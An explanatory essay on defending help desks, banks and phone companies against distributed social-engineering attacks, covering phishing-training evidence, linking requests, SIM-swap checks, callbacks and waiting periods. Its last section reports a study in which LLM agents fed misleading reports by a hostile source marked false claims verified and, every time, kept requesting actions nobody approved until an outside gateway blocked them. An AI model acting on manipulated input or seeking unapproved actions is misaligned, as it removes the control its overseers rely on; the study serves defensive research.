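Training has a poor record even against ordinary phishing. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) report an eight-month experiment in which UC San Diego Health sent more than 19,500 employees ten different fake phishing emails. Employees who clicked the link saw a training page, or an error message if they were in a randomly chosen control group. Training lowered the average failure rate by only about two percentage points, and how recently people had taken the compulsory annual course made no detectable difference. The choice of email mattered much more, since some fooled 1% or 2% of recipients and others more than 30%. Over half the training sessions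 ended within ten seconds.

A careful reader had some chance of spotting those emails, but the requests in a distributed attack may show no sign of fraud. The clerk at the museum's front desk gets a correctly completed courier form that looks the same as the forms for real couriers. If training makes her more suspicious in general, she will turn away honest couriers as readily as the thief's. Training is more useful where staff skip a required check, as Clorox alleges its help desk did.

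### What linking adds

The clerk could do better if she knew what the other desks had received. Suppose the odds that a requester is an attacker are 1 to 10,000, and that each request is ten times likelier to come from an attacker than from a genuine user. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, each independent request multiplies the odds by ten. After *n* requests, the odds are

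10ⁿ to 10,000.

After one request, the odds that the requester is an attacker are 10 to 10,000, a probability of about 0.1%. A desk that refused at this point would turn away 1,000 honest people for every attacker. After five linked requests, the odds are 100,000 to 10,000, a probability of about 91%. A company that stopped every such series would inconvenience one honest person for every ten attackers it caught. If five desks each saw only one of the requests, each would still put the probability at 0.1%.

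Because linking uses the requests that people granted, it can work even against an attacker whom hardly anybody turns away.

To connect the requests, though, the company needs a detail they share, and the requester's name may not be one because the attacker chooses it. At the museum, the loans office files the new address under the gallery, the storeroom files the crate under the painting, and the front desk files the courier under the day of the visit. If the thief used three names, a search by requester would not connect the requests. A search by loan would find all three if each desk had recorded the loan. Records should therefore identify the thing at risk as well as the person asking.

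Hurley reports in IT Brew that scammers kept switching phone numbers when they called DirecTech, the firm whose receptionist nearly bought the gift cards. The firm could still link the calls because its phone system showed the network address behind each one. Once the firm blocked calls by address, the scammers' calls stopped reaching staff. Scammers can disguise an address too, with a little more effort.

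### When honest requests come in groups

The 91% figure is calculated as if the requests were independent, but often they aren't. Losing a phone can lead a genuine employee to make five requests in one day: a new password, a new MFA device, a new number on file and restored access to two systems. After the first request, the company should expect the others from a genuine user, so they are weak evidence of whether this user is genuine.

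The table keeps the first request ten times likelier from an attacker and varies how much each later one adds.

| Linked requests | Later ones ten times likelier from an attacker | Later ones twice as likely | Later ones equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 9% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 91% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

In the middle case, an alarm that went off at five requests would flag about 60 honest employees for every attacker. Most of those employees would already be locked out, and another delay would be especially harmful to them.

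Counting requests is therefore a bad way to link them, and the company should instead look for combinations that no single honest event explains. *Payroll pirates target help desks to siphon employee paychecks* (Prince, 2025), an article for the login company Okta, describes criminals who ask a help desk to reset an employee's password, register their own MFA device and then change the bank details in the payroll system. A lost phone would explain the first two changes but not the third. An alert when bank details change soon after a password reset should catch this fraud with far fewer false warnings than counting requests, though it would still flag an honest employee whose stolen bag held both a phone and a bank card.

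### A link between phone companies and banks

The best evidence that linking works comes from SIM-swap fraud, in which a criminal gets a phone company to move a victim's number to a new SIM card. The criminal then receives the login codes the victim's bank sends by text. The phone company issues a SIM and the bank accepts a correct code, so neither decides to hand over the money. Many cases are close to a distributed attack, although criminals sometimes bribe employees.

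Securelist's *Large-scale SIM swap fraud* describes how Mozambique dealt with SIM swap fraud. The country's largest bank had averaged 17.2 cases a month. Phone companies then gave banks a way to check, during a transaction, whether a number had moved to a new SIM within a set period. Most banks blocked transactions for 48 hours after a change, and some for 72. After adopting the check, banks had almost no cases.

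That is a large effect, but Securelist gives no monthly figure for the period after the change and no formal comparison with banks that didn't take part. The scheme also combined a link with a waiting period, so it's unclear how much each contributed. Some of the crime moved to WhatsApp, where criminals began hijacking more accounts.

False alarms were manageable in Mozambique partly because the look-back period was short. GSMA's *UK bank detects SIM swaps at scale in real time* (2025), a case study from the mobile operators' trade body, describes a British bank that looked back 21 days. The bank made 3.1 million checks in March 2024, and about 31,000 (1%) found a recent swap. GSMA supposes for illustration that 1% of these were fraud attempts, which would mean 99 false alarms for every real one. If staff spent five minutes on each recent swap, the bank would need about 16 people working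 on them full-time. Instead, it feeds the results into fraud software that raises alerts according to risk.

If people change SIM cards at a steady rate, a 48-hour period would flag about a tenth as many people as a 21-day one. A criminal could wait until the period ended, but the victim's phone would have no service the whole time, and most people would find out why.

### Privacy and delay

A record that links all of an employee's requests can reveal a lot about them. For example, requests to change an address, change a bank account and take a week's leave might suggest a divorce. Few people would want the help desk to know that, and an intruder who gained access to the record would learn it too. NIST allows organisations to monitor login sessions for fraud, using signals such as location and typing rhythm, but requires them to include this monitoring in a privacy risk assessment.

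The Mozambican scheme avoids much of this problem because the phone company answers only "true" or "false". The bank never learns who changed the SIM or why. *OpenID RISC Profile Specification 1.0* (Scurtescu, Backman and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach. It is a standard that lets online services warn one another about changes to an account. One of its messages means somebody has started account recovery, and another means somebody has changed the recovery details. Neither has a field for the reason. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which publishes the standard, approved it in September 2025.

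Apple might have saved Mat Honan's Gmail account by warning Google that someone had just recovered his me.com address. Google could then have held back the password reset that arrived there 19 minutes after the call to Apple began. The standard says users should be able to opt out of such warnings. The opt-out takes effect only after a delay, because otherwise a hijacker would use it first.

Delays for legitimate users are harder to avoid. Mozambicans who had changed their own SIM cards had to wait two or three days to make an online transfer or, at some banks, prove their identity at a branch. A firm can reduce this inconvenience by delaying only dangerous actions. The accountant with a new phone could read her email at once but would have to wait two days to release payments.

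### Confirming through a contact already on file

A distributed attack fails if any request it depends on is refused, so a company can also defend itself by blocking individual steps. The obvious step to block is the use of a false identity. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) advises help desks never to reset a password for a caller without ringing the employee back on a known number. If the caller claims to work for a supplier, the agent should hang up and reach the supplier's account manager through contact details on file. Mandiant also tells desks to reject callers who offer only an employee number, a social security number or a manager's name, because the criminals it was tracking had obtained such details from earlier breaches.

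A callback works only if the contact details on file are right. The museum thief's first request was to change the partner gallery's contact address, so by Thursday a guard who wrote to the address on file would have reached the thief. NIST requires organisations to test a new recovery address by sending a code to it, but an attacker who submits their own address would receive the code and pass the test. It is safer to confirm a change through the old contact and to distrust the new one for a while.

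Each approver also needs separate evidence, because one false record can undermine every approval that relies on it. Mandiant recommends that the employee's known manager approve a reset through a separate channel. This adds the most if the manager speaks to the employee. Mandiant also advises agents to check the employee's calendar and treat any request from someone who is away as suspect by default. An impostor who called during the accountant's three months of leave would fail that check, however convincing the story was. The accountant might also fail it after she returned if nobody had updated her calendar.

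### Recovery as strong as login

Honan's attackers did not have to get past his normal login, because Apple's recovery procedure was easier. NIST's rules for recovering an account with MFA mostly close this gap, and a billing address and four card digits would not satisfy them. NIST's rules for adding a device also stop an intruder who has only a password from adding one to an account with MFA. Anyone adding a device must first log in at the highest authentication level the account supports or the level at which the device will be used, whichever is lower.

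NIST's highest login level requires a cryptographic key that cannot be copied off its device, but recovering such an account usually takes no more than recovering an ordinary MFA account. A code on paper and a code by email could be enough. NIST requires a biometric match, such as a comparison with the fingerprint or face recorded at enrolment, only for people who enrolled in person under the strictest identity check. An organisation that wants its administrators' account recovery to be as strong as their login therefore has to go beyond the standard.

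Okta's *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications* recommends that first-line staff have no power to reset passwords or to reset or register MFA devices. Winterford, an Okta vice president whom Prince interviewed, would let them issue only temporary access codes, and only after the caller has proved their identity. An attacker who deceives the first person to answer the phone then gets only temporary access. This makes retries less effective, because they work so well when attackers keep the access they gain, as they normally do. The protection fails if an attacker can use the temporary code to register a permanent device.

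For the most powerful accounts, Mandiant goes further and advises companies to refuse all resets by phone and to treat any reset "as a critical incident until proven otherwise", according to The Stack's *Invisible to EDR, hackers are gaining deep VMware persistence*. Such resets should be rare enough for a company to investigate every one.

Specops argues in Infosecurity Magazine that software should prevent an agent from starting a reset until the caller has passed the check. Specops sells that software, but the argument is sound. An agent can forget a written rule or skip it to please a caller, but can't start a reset that the software blocks. However, Okta, Mandiant and Specops base their advice on attacks they have seen, not on trials that measured how many attacks each rule prevents.

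### Waiting periods and notices

Someone who steals an account has to use it before the owner objects. A notice alerts the owner, and a waiting period gives the owner time to respond.

Suppose an owner takes eight hours on average to see a notice and is equally likely to see it at any moment. The owner would have only about an 8% chance of seeing it within the 39 minutes Honan's attackers needed. A 48-hour wait would raise that chance to over 99%.

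NIST's account recovery rules require organisations to let each user register at least two addresses for notices, and to send a recovery notice to all of them except, in most cases, postal addresses. If the only non-postal address is the one that received the recovery code, the organisation must also send a letter, since an intruder may be reading that inbox. This makes it harder for intruders to hide a recovery by deleting one email. But NIST sets no minimum wait before an organisation restores access, so an organisation can follow the rules and still let an intruder in within minutes.

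The ITU's *Security recommendations to protect against DFS SIM related risks* (2022), from the UN's telecommunications agency, applies the same idea to phone numbers. It recommends that phone companies notify users when someone requests a SIM swap. It also says that when a disused number passes to a new customer, financial providers should block any linked account until they verify who now holds the SIM.

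### Checking authority when the action happens

An approval written in a ticket can be wrong, out of date or invented. A company can instead have the payments system check its own list of permissions at the moment of payment and block any payment that the person isn't allowed to make, even if a note says a manager has approved it.

This stops false claims of approval but not approvals that honest people gave on a false premise, which are the kind a distributed attack collects. The museum's guard checked the name and the label at the last moment, and both were correct. So the final check has to cover more than permission. A payments system could also hold a payment if the user's login had recently been reset or the supplier's bank details had recently changed. The Mozambican banks did something similar when they asked about the SIM during the transaction.

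*Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested some of these ideas on AI agents. Twelve agents researched, verified and published short briefings about fictional events and supplies. One agent received misleading reports from a hostile source, while separate software kept the true records and permissions. The study had 1,080 units, ranging from one agent's decision to a run of the whole network. Many units shared a starting point, so they were not all independent trials.

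In one experiment, agents saw three reports that all relied on the same unsupported claim. They wrongly marked the claim as verified in 78.3% of cases when the reports came from several publishers and in 75.0% when they came from one, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the event briefings, the agents made this error every time in both conditions, so extra publishers could not have raised the error rate there. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the agents recognized the false agreement.

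Boots then had the agents reconsider after a correction notice. In both versions, all 12 agents learned that the original source was unreliable, but one version also listed the later reports that depended on it. Listing those reports cut the share of decisions that remained invalid from 14.4% to 8.1%, and the agents corrected 36 of 63 faulty reports instead of 16. The benefit was smaller, and no longer clearly distinguishable from chance, when the notice also included a reminder to check permissions.

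A help desk could use this result if it learns on Wednesday that Monday's caller was an impostor. Correcting Monday's ticket may not be enough. The help desk should also tell the manager and the administrator which of their approvals relied on that ticket, which it can do only if its records link the approvals to the ticket.

The reminders about permissions had no demonstrated benefit of their own. After the misleading reports, every coordinating agent kept requesting an action that nobody had approved, whatever correction it received. A gateway outside the agents blocked all of these requests, as Boots had designed it to do. The result therefore shows that the agents needed a gateway, but not how well one would withstand an attack.

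All the agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a very small model, and handled only two narrow kinds of task. They made some permission errors even without a hostile source. A stronger model would probably make fewer of these errors, but Boots's attacker never tried to get a real permission from someone entitled to grant it, and the gateway would have let that request through.
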